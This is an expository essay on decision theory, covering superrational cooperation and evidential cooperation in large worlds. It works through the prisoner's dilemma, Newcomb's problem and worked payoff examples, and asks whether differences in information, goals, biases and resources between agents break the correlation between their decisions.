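# Superrational cooperation between agents who differ in information, goals, biases and resources

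## Superrational cooperation and the similarity it assumes

In superrational cooperation, agents cooperate without communication, contracts or any means of punishment. Each agent cooperates because others who reason as it does will probably decide as it does, so its own choice is evidence of their choices, or even determines them. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The standard examples involve near-copies who face the same problem, but most agents with something to gain from one another differ in what they know, what they want, how they err and what they can do. It is not obvious that the argument still applies to them.

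### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

The argument starts from the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get credit for discovering the game. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. In the one-shot version, the familiar reasons for cooperating disappear because there is no later round in which to reward or punish anyone.

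Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, reprinted a column of June 1983 in which he argued that rational players should cooperate even so. He had written to twenty friends and asked each for a single letter, C or D, which would count as that friend's move against each of the other nineteen. If everyone sent C, everyone would get $57; if everyone sent D, everyone would get $19. (Fourteen of the twenty defected.)

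Hofstadter reasoned that if every player decides by reasoning alone, they will all make the same choice. A valid argument leads all reasoners to the same conclusion, just as two schoolchildren who have never met both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. The players therefore cannot split between C and D. Each gets $57 if they all send C or $19 if they all send D, so anyone who prefers $57 sends C. No player's letter causes another's, and Hofstadter thought the argument would hold even if the other players' answers already lay in sealed envelopes on the table, because if the last player reasoned their way to D, the earlier players would have done so too.

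Hofstadter used the word "superrational" for players who are rational, assume the others are rational, assume the others assume the same, and so on. According to the entry on the subject at LessWrong, an online forum, he conveyed the idea through examples and never published a full theory. The players in all his examples are in the same position, so the examples give little help with cases where players' positions differ.

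*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives a tidier version of the game. Twenty players, who each care only about their own bank balance, receive the same letter. A player who answers C (cooperate) gives each of the other nineteen $2, and a player who answers D (defect) gives herself $5. If all cooperate, each receives 19 × $2 = $38, and if all defect, each receives $5. A lone defector gets $43, and a lone cooperator gets nothing.

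Oesterheld gives the letter two possible endings, one stating that the players are all rational and the other that they think in similar ways about odd problems like this one. He prefers to argue from the second, because outside thought experiments no authority certifies anyone's rationality. If the players are all rational and share the same information, their decisions match perfectly, whereas similarity varies in degree, so one can ask how much a given difference reduces it.

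### Whether correlation is a reason at all

According to causal decision theory, an agent should judge an act only by what it causes. In the donation game, sending C causes nothing that the sender cares about, while sending D puts $5 in her account whatever the others do. So a causal decision theorist defects, even if the other nineteen players are exact copies of her, because she still cannot affect what they do.

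Evidential decision theory holds that an agent should judge an act by what she should expect, given that she performs it. If the players are exact, deterministic copies in identical surroundings, they all make the same choice. A player should therefore expect $38 if she sends C and $5 if she sends D. Oesterheld then allows small differences between the copies. One has forgotten a childhood memory, another plays better basketball, and a third read the letter in Arial instead of Times New Roman. These differences don't affect the reasoning, so a player who cooperates should still be nearly certain that the others will too.

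Some newer theories agree about copies for a different reason. Under functional decision theory, for instance, an agent should choose as though she were settling the output of a procedure that her copies also run. Oesterheld does not choose between these theories, since superrational cooperation works in most of them. They all take correlated decisions into account. Two decisions are correlated if learning one changes the probability of the other, although neither causes the other. The probabilities here are an agent's degrees of belief. Two copies who always acted alike would show no surprising pattern in a table of results, but someone who did not yet know what they would do could learn about the second by watching the first.

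*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) is the best-known statement of the dispute. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take or leave a visible thousand dollars, and she also receives a million if and only if a reliable process has predicted that she will leave the thousand. Lewis pointed out that a fellow prisoner who thinks the same way as the agent is such a process. With the other prisoner's choice in place of the prediction, each prisoner in the dilemma faces a Newcomb problem.

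He took the causal side. He argued that an agent who takes the thousand has a thousand more than she would have had otherwise, because her choice doesn't affect whether she gets the million, and he held to this however alike the two prisoners might be. The other side answers that only people who leave the thousand can justifiably expect the million. The two sides agree on the facts but disagree about which question a rational agent should ask. The causal answer has been more popular. Oesterheld, who rejects it, cites a survey published in 2014 in which about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking the thousand and about 20% favoured leaving it. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking it.

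One objection to the evidential side is that cooperating only improves an agent's forecast of what others do and changes nothing elsewhere. Lukas Gloor replies in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* that the same is true of flipping a light switch, because in a lawful universe nobody changes what was going to happen, and all anyone can do is act in the way that makes the best forecast come true. A causal decision theorist can answer that the light would have stayed off if she had not touched the switch, whereas the copy in the next room would have acted the same whatever she did. Gloor's reply shows that the objection was badly put, but I don't think it persuades anyone who shares Lewis's view.

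The two sides agree more when an agent can commit before the choice. Suppose that someone will copy a causal decision theorist tonight and set the copies to play the donation game tomorrow. She should commit today to cooperating, because that commitment will cause what every copy does. Once the copies exist, that reason no longer applies, and it never applied to strangers who merely resemble her. With strangers, the two sides disagree completely, and causal decision theorists hold that she should defect however similar they are. Differences between agents are a problem only for someone who thinks similarity is a reason to cooperate, so the rest of the discussion assumes that correlation does count as a reason.

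### How much similarity is enough

An agent's evidential influence over another, written r, is the probability that the other cooperates if the agent does, minus the probability that the other cooperates if the agent does not:

r = P(other cooperates | agent cooperates) − P(other cooperates | agent defects)

Against an exact copy r is 1. Against someone whose choice has nothing to do with the agent's own it is 0.

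An agent deciding whether to cooperate with another loses an amount c if it cooperates and gains b if the other cooperates. Its expected gain is b × P(other cooperates | agent cooperates) − c if it cooperates, and b × P(other cooperates | agent defects) if it defects. The difference is b × r − c, where r is the first probability minus the second. So the agent should cooperate when b × r is greater than c.

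Suppose the agent thinks the other will match its choice 80% of the time, whichever it makes. Then the other cooperates with probability 0.8 if the agent cooperates and 0.2 if it defects, so r is 0.6. The benefit has to exceed c / 0.6, which is 5/3 of the cost. Giving up $3 is worthwhile if the other's cooperation is worth more than $5.

In 1979, Lewis averaged the probability that the players' choices match if one player cooperates and the probability that they match if that player defects. He showed that evidential reasoning favours cooperating when this average exceeds (1 + c/b) / 2. The average equals (1 + r) / 2, so his condition is equivalent to r > c/b. If cooperating costs a thousand dollars and gives the other player a million, the average need only exceed 0.5005, so the other player can be a very poor replica. Below the threshold, evidential and causal decision theory both recommend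 defection.

Agents can often make the same choice even when neither influences the other. In a population where 90% defect no matter what, a defector matches a random member nine times in ten, and a cooperator matches one time in ten. The average is one half, so r is zero, even though the defector's match rate alone looks like a strong correlation.

The threshold also depends heavily on the payoffs. In the donation game, a cooperator gives up $5 and has nineteen others who might each send her $2, so if she has the same influence over each of them, she needs r above 5/38, or about 0.13. Hofstadter's game had a much higher threshold. His players each got $3 from a pairing if both cooperated and $1 if both defected, while a defector got $5 from a pairing with a cooperator, who got nothing. If the chance of a match is the same for either choice, cooperating earns more on average only when that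 chance is above 5/7, which means r above about 0.43, so two people could be similar enough to cooperate in the donation game but not in Hofstadter's.

### Partners out of reach

Most of the writing on differences between agents concerns evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which is superrational cooperation with agents too far away to interact with. Oesterheld proposed it in 2017 under the name multiverse-wide superrationality. If the universe is vast enough, it contains many agents who reason much as we do and who care about what happens in places they can never reach. One might care only about reducing suffering but live where little is left. Further work on it might be worth 1 to her, while the same effort would be worth 100 to people who value art or knowledge. Another might love art, have plenty of it, and live among suffering that she could easily relieve. The two can't communicate,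 but if they reason alike, each one's decision to help values she doesn't share is evidence that the other does the same, and both benefit. Leslie (1991) had already written of "quasi-causing" what one's double does in a distant half of the universe, though a double doesn't raise the difficulty that these two agents' differences do.

The difficulty is that ECL requires agents to be both different and similar. The gains come from differences in goals, since agents with the same goals would mostly serve each other anyway, but the agents' influence on each other depends on similarity. Oesterheld answers that agents can hold different values while deciding by similar methods. He looks beyond Earth for partners because people on Earth usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide, and because he doubts that real decision-makers are often nearly as similar as the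 thought experiments assume.

### Gloor's question

Differences between the players hardly affect the case for defecting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dominance argument requires each player to know only her own payoffs, and it works just as well when the two players' payoffs are unequal. Hofstadter's case for cooperating, by contrast, relied on the players seeing that their situation was symmetric. In *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, Badici (2023) reports that philosophers have raised a related objection to Lewis, that differences in what the parties know undermine his claim that the two problems are the same.

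For ECL the question came from Gloor (2018), in *Cooperation heuristics*, a post that he labelled highly speculative. He assumed that superrational cooperation works between agents who have highly similar ways of deciding and who also find themselves in highly similar decision situations, a decision situation being what an agent knows, wants and can do at the moment of choice. Then he asked whether differences in information, goals, biases and resources stop those situations from being "relevantly similar". (His own answer is that they make cooperation messy without breaking it.)

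Much depends on what "relevantly" means, and Gloor's earlier introduction for the Center on Long-Term Risk gives some idea. If one agent must decide whether to press a red button and another whether to press a blue one, and the buttons do the same thing, the colour almost certainly does not matter. It also does not matter if one agent stands to win apples and the other money, provided they want their prizes equally. If pressing the button would help one agent and harm the other, that difference is bound to matter. In an intermediate case, both would gain but one would gain far more, and Gloor says only that the size of the gap might make a difference. He admits that it is very hard to tell which aspects of an agent's reasoning matter.

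Any difference between two agents' decision situations, or between their habits of reasoning, is an asymmetry. Gloor, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, gave nine examples and did not claim that the list was complete. They sort roughly under his four heads:

| Head | Example | What differs between the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Knowledge about other value systems | How much an agent knows about what its possible partners want |
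| Information | Degree of being known | How well others understand the agent's values; many know utilitarianism, few know a parochial creed |
| Goals | Frequency | How common the agent's values are among superrational reasoners |
| Goals | Benefitability | How easily anyone can do something for those values |
| Biases | Cooperation saliency | How readily the thought of cooperating occurs to the agent |
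| Biases | Sunk costs and risk aversion | What the agent has already invested elsewhere, and how much risk it will accept in changing course |
| Biases | Mainstream bias | Whether the agent leans towards or away from what its community admires |
| Resources | Civilizational maturity | How far the agent's society has developed |
| Resources | Expertise | What the agent is good at, and so where it has an advantage over others |

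Some of these examples don't fit neatly into one category. Risk aversion can be a reasonable preference rather than a bias, and an older civilization can do more but presumably also knows more.

Asymmetries can undermine cooperation in two ways. Some change r directly. If one agent readily thinks of cooperating and the other hardly ever does, the first learns little about the second from its own decision. Others seem at first to change only the stakes. Suppose two agents each face a cost of 1 and put r at 0.6, so the benefit to each must exceed a threshold of 5/3. The first has values that are easy to serve and would receive 2, while the second has values that are hard to serve and would receive 1.5. By the same correct reasoning, the first should cooperate and the second should defect. But if each can work out the other's position, neither should have put r at 0.6.

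## The case that cooperation survives because agents share a rule

When two agents have unequal stakes, it can be right for one to cooperate and the other to defect, so neither can treat its own act as evidence that the other will act the same way. Gloor argues, in his post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, that whether their decisions are correlated depends on how abstractly the agents view them. If one is deciding whether to fund a hospital and the other whether to fund an orchestra, their decisions may have little in common. But both are also choosing a rule for deciding whom to help, and at that level they may face the same decision. On this view, the agents' choices of policy are correlated, where a policy is a rule that assigns an act to every situation the agent might be in. Agents who choose the same policy can still act differently when their situations differ.

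### Policies and acts

People often predict what one person will do from what another did for the same reason. In an example from Oesterheld, a woman wounds her right arm and bandages it with her left hand. Later, a man wounds his left arm. Anyone who saw the first accident will expect him to bandage it with his right hand, although that reverses what she did, because he also wants to stop the bleeding. Oesterheld adds that such correlations are even clearer to an agent considering her own decision, since she knows her reasons from the inside.

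Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* applies the same idea to cooperation by using "action" broadly, to include deciding by a particular procedure. It is hard to say what action by a distant agent would correspond to a particular donation, but much easier to say what would correspond to a resolution to avoid doing large harm to other people's values. According to *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL, this kind of influence is a property of particular decisions, not of agents. Two agents might therefore have no influence over each other's choice of project but a good deal over each other's choice of rule.

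In some games the players can succeed only if they act differently. Oesterheld adapts one from Hofstadter, in which a trillionaire named Platonia writes to twenty people. If exactly five reply, each of the five receives a billion dollars. Otherwise nobody receives anything. The players are therefore certain to lose if they all act alike. Without further help, their best strategy is for each to reply with probability 1/4, which gives about a 20% chance of exactly five replies. But suppose each letter has a different number from 1 to 20 on the back, and before looking, all the players settle on the rule "reply if your number is 5 or lower". Exactly five then reply, although all twenty made the same decision about which rule to follow.

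Even exact copies can need a policy, which assigns an output to every possible input, in order to coordinate. The LessWrong entry *Updateless decision theory* reports that Wei Dai, who proposed the theory, found that its first version sometimes fails to coordinate. In his example, two identical agents with the same preferences receive different inputs and have to give different outputs. If each looks only for the best output for its own input, they cannot settle who should do what. The remedy is to choose the whole policy at once.

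Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives a formal version. Every agent has a type, which consists of its values and its circumstances, and a strategy assigns an act to each type. If the agents' contributions simply add up, an agent of type t can expect the following from a strategy:

EU(t) = u(t → t) + (n − 1) × Σ P(t′ | t) × u(t′ → t)

Here n is the number of agents, and P(t′ | t) is the probability that an agent of type t assigns to any given other agent being of type t′. u(t′ → t) is the value that an agent of type t′ produces for type t by doing its part in the strategy, and the sum runs over all types. When n is large, the first term hardly matters, because almost everything an agent cares about happens elsewhere. The formula doesn't require two types to act alike, but the cooperators do need to share a goal. Treutlein proves that unless they all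 maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, they could have made someone better off without making anyone worse off.

### Cooperation heuristics

A compromise utility function is a weighted sum of this kind that each cooperator agrees to maximise. Gloor thinks that consulting one for every decision would be much too laborious for humans, and that their estimates would be much too noisy. He instead suggests cooperation heuristics, which are simple, usable policies for deciding whom to help and when. One modest heuristic is to help other cooperators' values when the help is large and requires little sacrifice, and not to damage them for a small gain. Following it is unlikely to lead to serious mistakes, but it is vague and misses most of the possible gains.

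Oesterheld lists some stronger heuristics. One is to serve whichever prominent values the decision affects most. Another is that when cooperators are about evenly divided over an issue, such as gun control, both sides stop spending on it, since their efforts would cancel out, and put the money into something they both value.

Oesterheld also argues that agents should give one another's gains the same weight as their own. Suppose two agents in symmetrical positions each get a chance to either take x for themselves or give the other slightly more than x. If both favour themselves even a little, they will sometimes both keep x, although each would have received more if both had given. This supports the rule "help when the other gains more than you lose".

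Gloor sees two main ways for such rules to produce gains. The first is comparative advantage, which an agent has when it can help some set of values while sacrificing less than others would. The second is a convergent priority, an aim that several value systems share even if it is nobody's first choice. His examples are reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster) and encouraging people to judge acts by their consequences.

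Gloor pictures the result as a map of clusters. Value systems A, B, C and D all favour some project x, while E, F, G and H all favour y. Someone who holds A and works on x does nothing directly for E. But if she chose x because she follows the rule "work on what your values share with others", she has evidence that people who hold B, C and D are also working on x, and that the second cluster is forming around y. The clusters overlap, since A, F and H might also share a third project, z. Some agents spend part of their time outside their cluster, serving values that hardly anyone else can help, because they have the right talent or job. An earlier draft of the post for the Center on Long-Term Risk adds value systems that share no aims with any others, and so give and receive help only through comparative advantage. Agents also drop projects they would have pursued on their own if those projects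 would harm other cooperators. Gloor concedes that the map soon becomes confusing, and that people might get it wrong badly enough to gain nothing. His hope rests on the rule behind the map, which can stay simple even when the resulting pattern of actions is complicated.

Gloor distrusts claims like "reducing existential risk is good from the standpoint of superrational cooperation". If everyone hears this and works on the same popular project, each may be doing something useful, but nobody helps the values that are hard to serve. He thinks it is safer to describe a heuristic, rather than a project, as good for all the cooperators. For example, he suggests setting aside an hour each month to pick a value system at random and look for a low-effort way to help it. People who follow this rule will spend the hour on different things, and some will help the rare values.

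The two sources of gain carry different risks. Working on a convergent priority promotes an agent's own values somewhat even if nobody else cooperates. Comparative advantage may lead her to do something neutral or bad by her own values, so she needs to be much more confident that others are following the rule carefully. Gloor tentatively thinks convergent priorities are safer, although comparative advantage may bring particularly large gains.

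An agent also has to decide how many value systems to consider. Gloor suggests that humans should mostly help the value systems they know from Earth. If they do, civilizations with wholly alien values will probably help the ones they know too, which seems an efficient division of labour. An agent wouldn't necessarily get more help by having more partners, because each partner would have less attention to give to any one set of values.

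### Ann and Bo

Suppose Ann can make 1 unit for herself or 10 for Bo, and Bo can make 2 units for himself or 1 for Ann.

| What they do | Ann gets | Bo gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither helps | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both help | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Only Ann helps | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Only Bo helps | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If Ann and Bo can only match each other's acts, the choice is between the first two rows. Helping together raises the average from 1.5 to 5.5, but Ann gets 1 unit either way. She gives up a unit to help and receives one if Bo helps, so she breaks even if her evidential influence over him is 1 and should keep her unit if it is any less.

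Now suppose that both follow the rule "help when the other gains more than you lose". If Ann helps, she loses 1 unit and Bo gains 10, so she helps. If Bo helps, he loses 2 and Ann gains 1, so he doesn't. They act in opposite ways while following the same rule. Their average is 6 units, which is higher than if both had helped or neither had. But Bo has all 12 units and Ann has none, so she is worse off than if neither had helped.

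The high average gives Ann no reason to follow the rule if she cares only about her own units and knows that she and Bo are alone. She might have a reason if she did not yet know her role and was equally likely to be in either position. If she follows the rule, she loses 1 unit in Ann's position. In Bo's position she loses nothing, and her chance of receiving 10 units rises by r, her influence over the other player's choice of rule. On average she gains (10r − 1) / 2, so she should follow the rule if r is above 0.1. This reason disappears once she learns that she is Ann, unless she is updateless and still does what she would have committed to before she knew.

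The players in the numbered version of Platonia's game have less reason to break their rule than Ann, who can always do better by breaking hers. A player who finds 12 on the back of her letter wins nothing, but she could not win by breaking the rule either, because a sixth reply would cancel the prizes.

Ann might also have a reason to help Bo, even knowing her role, if other agents who follow the rule can help her. Suppose a third agent, Cy, can make 1 unit for himself or 10 for Ann. Cy's position towards Ann is just like Ann's towards Bo, so her decision to help is fairly good evidence about his. She gives up 1 unit and gains 10r, where r is now her influence over Cy, so she should again help if r is above 0.1, even if Bo never does anything for her. Oesterheld works out an idealised case in which many perfectly correlated agents each either serve themselves or help one other agent picked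 at random. If they help, each can expect to receive help once on average, so they all gain whenever the help is worth more to the recipient than what the giver gives up.

A large universe does not necessarily contain a Cy. If it contained only Anns and Bos, every Ann would give and every Bo would keep, and Ann would fare no better than before. Suppose instead that "Ann's units" are progress towards some cause, which she values wherever it occurs. In Treutlein's model, she would compare what the cause gains from other types with what it loses when agents of her own type give up their units, weighting each by how common she thinks those types are. If everyone follows the rule, the cause loses 1 unit for each Ann and gains 10 for each Cy. She therefore expects a net gain only if she thinks there is more than one Cy for every ten Anns.

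If there are no Cys, Ann and Bo can still find a plan that benefits them both. Ann could toss a coin and help only on heads, while Bo always helps. She would then expect 1.5 units and he would expect 5, each more than they would get alone. The average would be only 3.25, so giving Ann a share greatly reduces total output. Gloor would accept some loss of this kind, because he wants heuristics that give every value system equal gains as long as everyone follows them diligently. A rule that always sacrificed Ann's values would not do that.

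Finnveden's proposal has a similar requirement. Each agent looks for a joint policy, which assigns an act to everyone, and all of them must expect to gain by following it. In his example, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any sum he likes. Each thinks that following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. If Bob sends $2.33, Alice pays $1 for an expected return of half of $2.33, and Bob pays $2.33 for an expected return of half of $5, so each expects to gain about 17 cents. They pay different amounts in different ways, and neither has to hope that there is an agent like Cy.

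### What the agents must already share

The argument does show that correlated agents need not act alike. Anyone who accepts that an agent's choice is evidence about her copies' choices should also accept the rule in Platonia's game, under which identical players act differently. So even though Ann should give and Bo should keep, their decisions may still be related.

This argument does not show that Ann and Bo will choose the same rule. Gloor says that agents interested in cooperating have an incentive to pick whichever common procedure yields the most, but they will pick the same one only if they agree on which that is. Oesterheld points out that exact copies in Platonia's game could pick any five numbers and be sure of a match, whereas players who are only similar need a set that stands out, such as 1 to 5. If the player holding number 3 had settled on 16 to 20 instead, only four people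 would reply and nobody would be paid. Ann and Bo also have opposed interests, since Bo gets 12 units under the rule and expects 5 from the coin toss, while Ann gets nothing under the rule and expects 1.5 from the coin toss. Each could sincerely describe their preferred plan as the one that all reasonable cooperators would choose.

Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who would like everyone to follow the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The others have no reason to adopt it. If they reason as he does, each will exempt herself instead, so his exempting himself is evidence that the others will defect. This argument excludes rules that mention names, but not rules that merely happen to suit the person who proposes them.

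Oesterheld compares the difficulty to one in Kant's ethics. Kant told agents to act only on maxims (the principles behind their acts) that they could will everyone to follow, but nobody seems to have a precise method for identifying which maxim an act expresses. Oesterheld thinks correlations have one advantage, because a correct theory of decision and of learning from evidence would settle which decisions are correlated. If he is right, Ann cannot create a correlation with Bo by describing her choice in terms that cover his. The description helps only if it identifies something that drives both their decisions, and nobody yet has the theory she would need to check whether it does.

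Finnveden is unsure whether his own procedure still works when everyone is guessing wildly at the others' beliefs, and at their beliefs about beliefs. He is also unsure whether following a rough version in good faith gives an agent evidence about far more sophisticated agents, who might change the procedure a good deal on reflection.

Gloor's introduction for the Center on Long-Term Risk calls the link between agents with different goals "far from a trivial assumption". In favour of the link, he observes that effective altruists (people who try to do the most good they can) sometimes share values but disagree strongly about decision theory, and sometimes the reverse. This is some evidence that values do not determine how people make decisions, but it does not show how strongly values influence them. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*,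 sketches a model in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who do not. Suppose there are as many Cys as Anns, and Ann's choice of rule has an influence of 0.8 over the other Anns but only 0.05 over the Cys. If she chose to cooperate, her cause would lose 0.8 of a unit for every Ann and gain only 0.5 for every Cy, so she should keep her unit even though each Cy could do ten times as much for her cause as an Ann gives up.

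## The case that differences break the correlation

DiGiovanni's doubt about agents with different values applies to other differences too. An agent can gain by choosing a cooperative rule only if her choice is correlated with the choices of agents who can help her, and any large difference between them may prevent that correlation.

### Reasons that the other agent lacks

When a wounded woman bandages her arm, she gains evidence that other bleeding people are doing the same, but not that people in general are. Oesterheld generalizes that if an agent does something only because of some reason X, the act is no evidence about agents who do not know or care about X. The reason screens off the act, so once the agent knows why it acted, the act provides no further evidence about those agents. The agent's evidential influence over them, r, is zero.

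A difference in attitudes toward superrationality can also break the correlation. Oesterheld imagines a donation game against nineteen people who mock superrationality at every opportunity. A player who cooperates for superrational reasons should not take her choice as evidence that they will cooperate too, however much they resemble her in other ways.

Many of the asymmetries on Gloor's list could give one agent a reason that another lacks. An agent whose values are easy to serve can expect plenty of help, unlike one whose values are hard to serve. If the first agent cooperates because she expects this help, her decision gives her no evidence about what the second will do.

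Oesterheld's answer to a standard objection to evidential decision theory suggests that few partners might remain. The objection uses a hypothetical case from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory, in which a gene makes people both fond of chewing gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses, although chewing gum helps protect against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Everyone should therefore chew, but chewing is a sign of the gene, so evidential reasoning seems to advise against it. Oesterheld replies that the people in the study presumably chewed because they felt like it. Someone who reads the study and decides by evidential decision theory has a different reason, so her decision may give her no evidence about whether she has the gene.

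The same reply limits ECL. If an agent decides to cooperate after a long train of thought about distant reasoners, her decision is evidence about others who reason in much the same way, but not about agents who are kind from habit or sympathy, or who have never considered the matter. Oesterheld distinguishes superrational cooperation from the chewing case because a gene causes the chewing, while superrational players are linked by the similarity of their decision procedures. But that link also extends only to agents whose procedures are similar.

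The best answer is that agents who differ can still act on the same reason. An agent whose values are easy to serve and one whose values are hard to serve can both cooperate because "the other gains much more than I lose." If so, a difference breaks the correlation only when it affects the reasons on which the agents act. An agent can check this by asking whether she would have made the same decision in the other's position. Suppose she cooperates for an expected benefit of 2. If she would also have cooperated for 1.5, the difference in benefits did not affect her decision. But if she would have defected at 1.5, she cannot treat her cooperation as evidence that someone who stands to gain 1.5 will cooperate. This test could rule out most potential partners, though Oesterheld thinks enough would remain in a vast universe even if 99.99% of agents dropped out.

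### Near-copies have little to trade

ECL needs partners who have different goals but decide alike, and there may be hardly any. Perhaps a person's decisions correlate only with those of very close copies, who would share most of her goals. She might still need to coordinate with these copies, as the players in Platonia's game do, but she would have little to trade with them.

Oesterheld is sceptical of this objection because decision theories, at least as currently conceived, are compatible with a very large range of minds. Two agents can both use evidential decision theory even if they assign conditional probabilities differently. He admits that it is hard to draw firm conclusions without an agreed, formal theory of decision or of learning from evidence.

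For Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, a shared decision theory is not nearly enough. Buhler accepts ECL in theory but argues that it should not change anyone's priorities in practice. He thinks that two agents' decisions are linked only if they meet three conditions:

- They accept compatible decision theories.
- They process information similarly enough to reach the same beliefs, from the same inputs, about whether their decisions are linked.
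- They have met compatible evidence.

Oesterheld's reply mainly addresses the first condition. The second is a problem for his reply because agents who assign conditional probabilities differently might disagree about whether they are linked.

Buhler thinks the correlation between decisions is fragile even within one person. In his example, two versions of a woman called Alice learn the same fact on different days, in different moods and from different people, and may come to unrelated conclusions. He compares agents who think alike to animals that look and behave alike, which usually have a common ancestor and are much more rarely unrelated species that evolved the same form. In the same way, an agent whose decisions are linked to Alice's probably has a similar origin and so similar values. Any exceptions would have become linked to her by some narrow, unusual route, so she cannot assume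 that their values are typical of superrational cooperators. If she guesses wrongly, she gives up some of what she wants for agents who do nothing for her in return.

Buhler says that he asserted these views more strongly than he held them and that part of the case relies on intuition. When he later posted the essay, he added that it did not necessarily reflect his current views and that DiGiovanni had made the same case better.

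The point about moods seems less damaging than Buhler suggests. Moods could weaken the link between two decisions without destroying it, whereas Buhler, for simplicity, treats decisions as either linked or not. Suppose two agents would reason their way to the same answer, with C and D seeming equally likely beforehand. Each has a 70% chance of following the reasoning and otherwise acts on a passing mood, which is as likely to favour C as D and is independent of the other's mood. Then r is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is well above the 0.13 a player needs in the donation game and slightly above the 0.43 she needs in Hofstadter's.

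A connection between values and ways of thinking would weaken the case for cooperation more. With as many Cys as Anns, Ann should help only if her influence over the Cys is more than a tenth of her influence over the other Anns. Moods that weaken both links equally don't change this ratio, which was one to sixteen in the earlier example. DiGiovanni thinks the case against relying on ECL holds at least for humans and early AI systems, and probably for advanced superintelligences too. Buhler's comparison with animals is some reason to expect agents who think alike to have similar values, but we can't tell from it whether the ratio is one to five or one to fifty, and Ann's decision depends on that.

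### How to describe a decision

Gloor's answer to asymmetries was that agents choosing between different acts may still be choosing between the same rules. But a general enough description fits any two agents. A donor choosing between hospitals and a spider choosing where to spin its web are both "deciding how to use what they have". A more detailed description can distinguish even exact copies, for example by which room each is in. If an agent may choose how to describe the situation, it can apparently gain or lose partners at will.

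Kant's maxims raise the same problem. A man breaks a promise to meet a friend because his neighbour needs a lift to hospital. His maxim might be "break promises when they are inconvenient" or "put emergencies before appointments", and he could will everyone to follow the second much more easily than the first. Oesterheld expects the right theory to settle which decisions are correlated, but he adds that its answer probably depends on priors, the probabilities an agent assigns before seeing any evidence. In that case, two agents with different priors could both reason correctly and still disagree about whether their decisions are correlated.

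Even so, renaming a decision does not change any probabilities. Under the rule "help when the other gains more than you lose", Ann gives and Bo keeps, so one can describe both as following it. But a selfish Bo would keep his units too. If Ann thinks he will keep them with probability 0.95 whether she gives or not, she has no influence over what he does, however she describes her choice. A description is useful to her only if it divides the options so that her choice among them changes the probability of the other agent's choice. "Deciding how to use what one has" describes Ann whether she gives or keeps, so it gives her no evidence about anyone.

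Dennis's policy of exempting himself by name does divide the options, but it leaves out why he likes the policy. He is really following the rule "exempt yourself", and if all twenty players of the donation game follow that rule, each gets $5 instead of $38.

An exemption that mentions no names can fail in the same way. Someone whose values are hard to serve might propose "cooperate, unless your values are hard to serve". This could be fair, since the condition affects what agents gain from cooperating. But if she likes it only because it excuses her, she should expect others to find conditions that excuse them. Agents from young civilizations might exempt the young, and agents who have invested heavily in other projects might exempt heavy investors. She can apply the earlier check by asking whether she would still favour the exemption if her own values were easy to serve.

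### The outcomes in which only one player cooperates

Oesterheld cites the game theorist Ken Binmore for the standard analysis of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player should defect because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other does. When the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out this analysis, it uses symmetry only to show that what holds for one player's payoffs also holds for the other's. The superrational argument uses symmetry to conclude that the players will choose alike, so the only outcomes to compare are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A defender of the standard analysis can object that this wrongly excludes the outcomes in which only one player cooperates. If those outcomes were impossible, cooperating would be better, but the players would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma.

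An agent who reasons with r can weigh all four outcomes by their probabilities. In Hofstadter's game, a player who defects against a cooperator gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. The table shows a player's expected payoff from one pairing if the other player is as likely to match cooperation as defection.

| Chance of a match | If she cooperates | If she defects |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3.00 | $1.00 |
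| 80% | $2.40 | $1.80 |
| 70% | $2.10 | $2.20 |

A player who ignored the unequal outcomes would always use the first row. She would cooperate in both cases, which is right at 80% but wrong at 70%. The objection is therefore a good one against players who treat rough similarity as identity.

The problem is more serious when the players differ. Hofstadter concluded that the players would choose alike because they were all in the same position. Ann and Bo are not, so they might choose different rules. Suppose Ann follows the coin-toss plan, in which she helps half the time and Bo always helps, while Bo follows the rule "help when the other gains more than you lose" and keeps his units. Ann can then expect 0.5 units and Bo 7. Ann would have had 1 unit if she had never helped. An agent can allow for this by estimating how likely the other is to choose the same rule, but can't base that estimate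 on symmetry, as players in Hofstadter's game could.

Differences might even make the unequal outcomes more likely than the equal ones. Then r would be negative, and cooperating would make the other agent's cooperation less likely. Oesterheld doubts this is common. Someone who thinks 0.1% of the agents who have considered ECL cooperate, and then learns that one randomly chosen agent does, would naturally raise her estimate a little. She would have to lower it if that agent were negatively correlated with the rest. A few eccentric agents may reason as she does and then do the opposite, but Oesterheld does not expect evolution to produce many of them.

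There is also a mathematical limit on how negatively correlated the choices of several agents can be. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. Oesterheld measures the correlation between two agents' choices by their covariance, which for a choice between two options lies between −1/4 and 1/4. Among n agents, the average covariance between pairs cannot be lower than −1 / (4(n − 1)). For twenty players, the average can be as low as about −0.013 and as high as 0.25.

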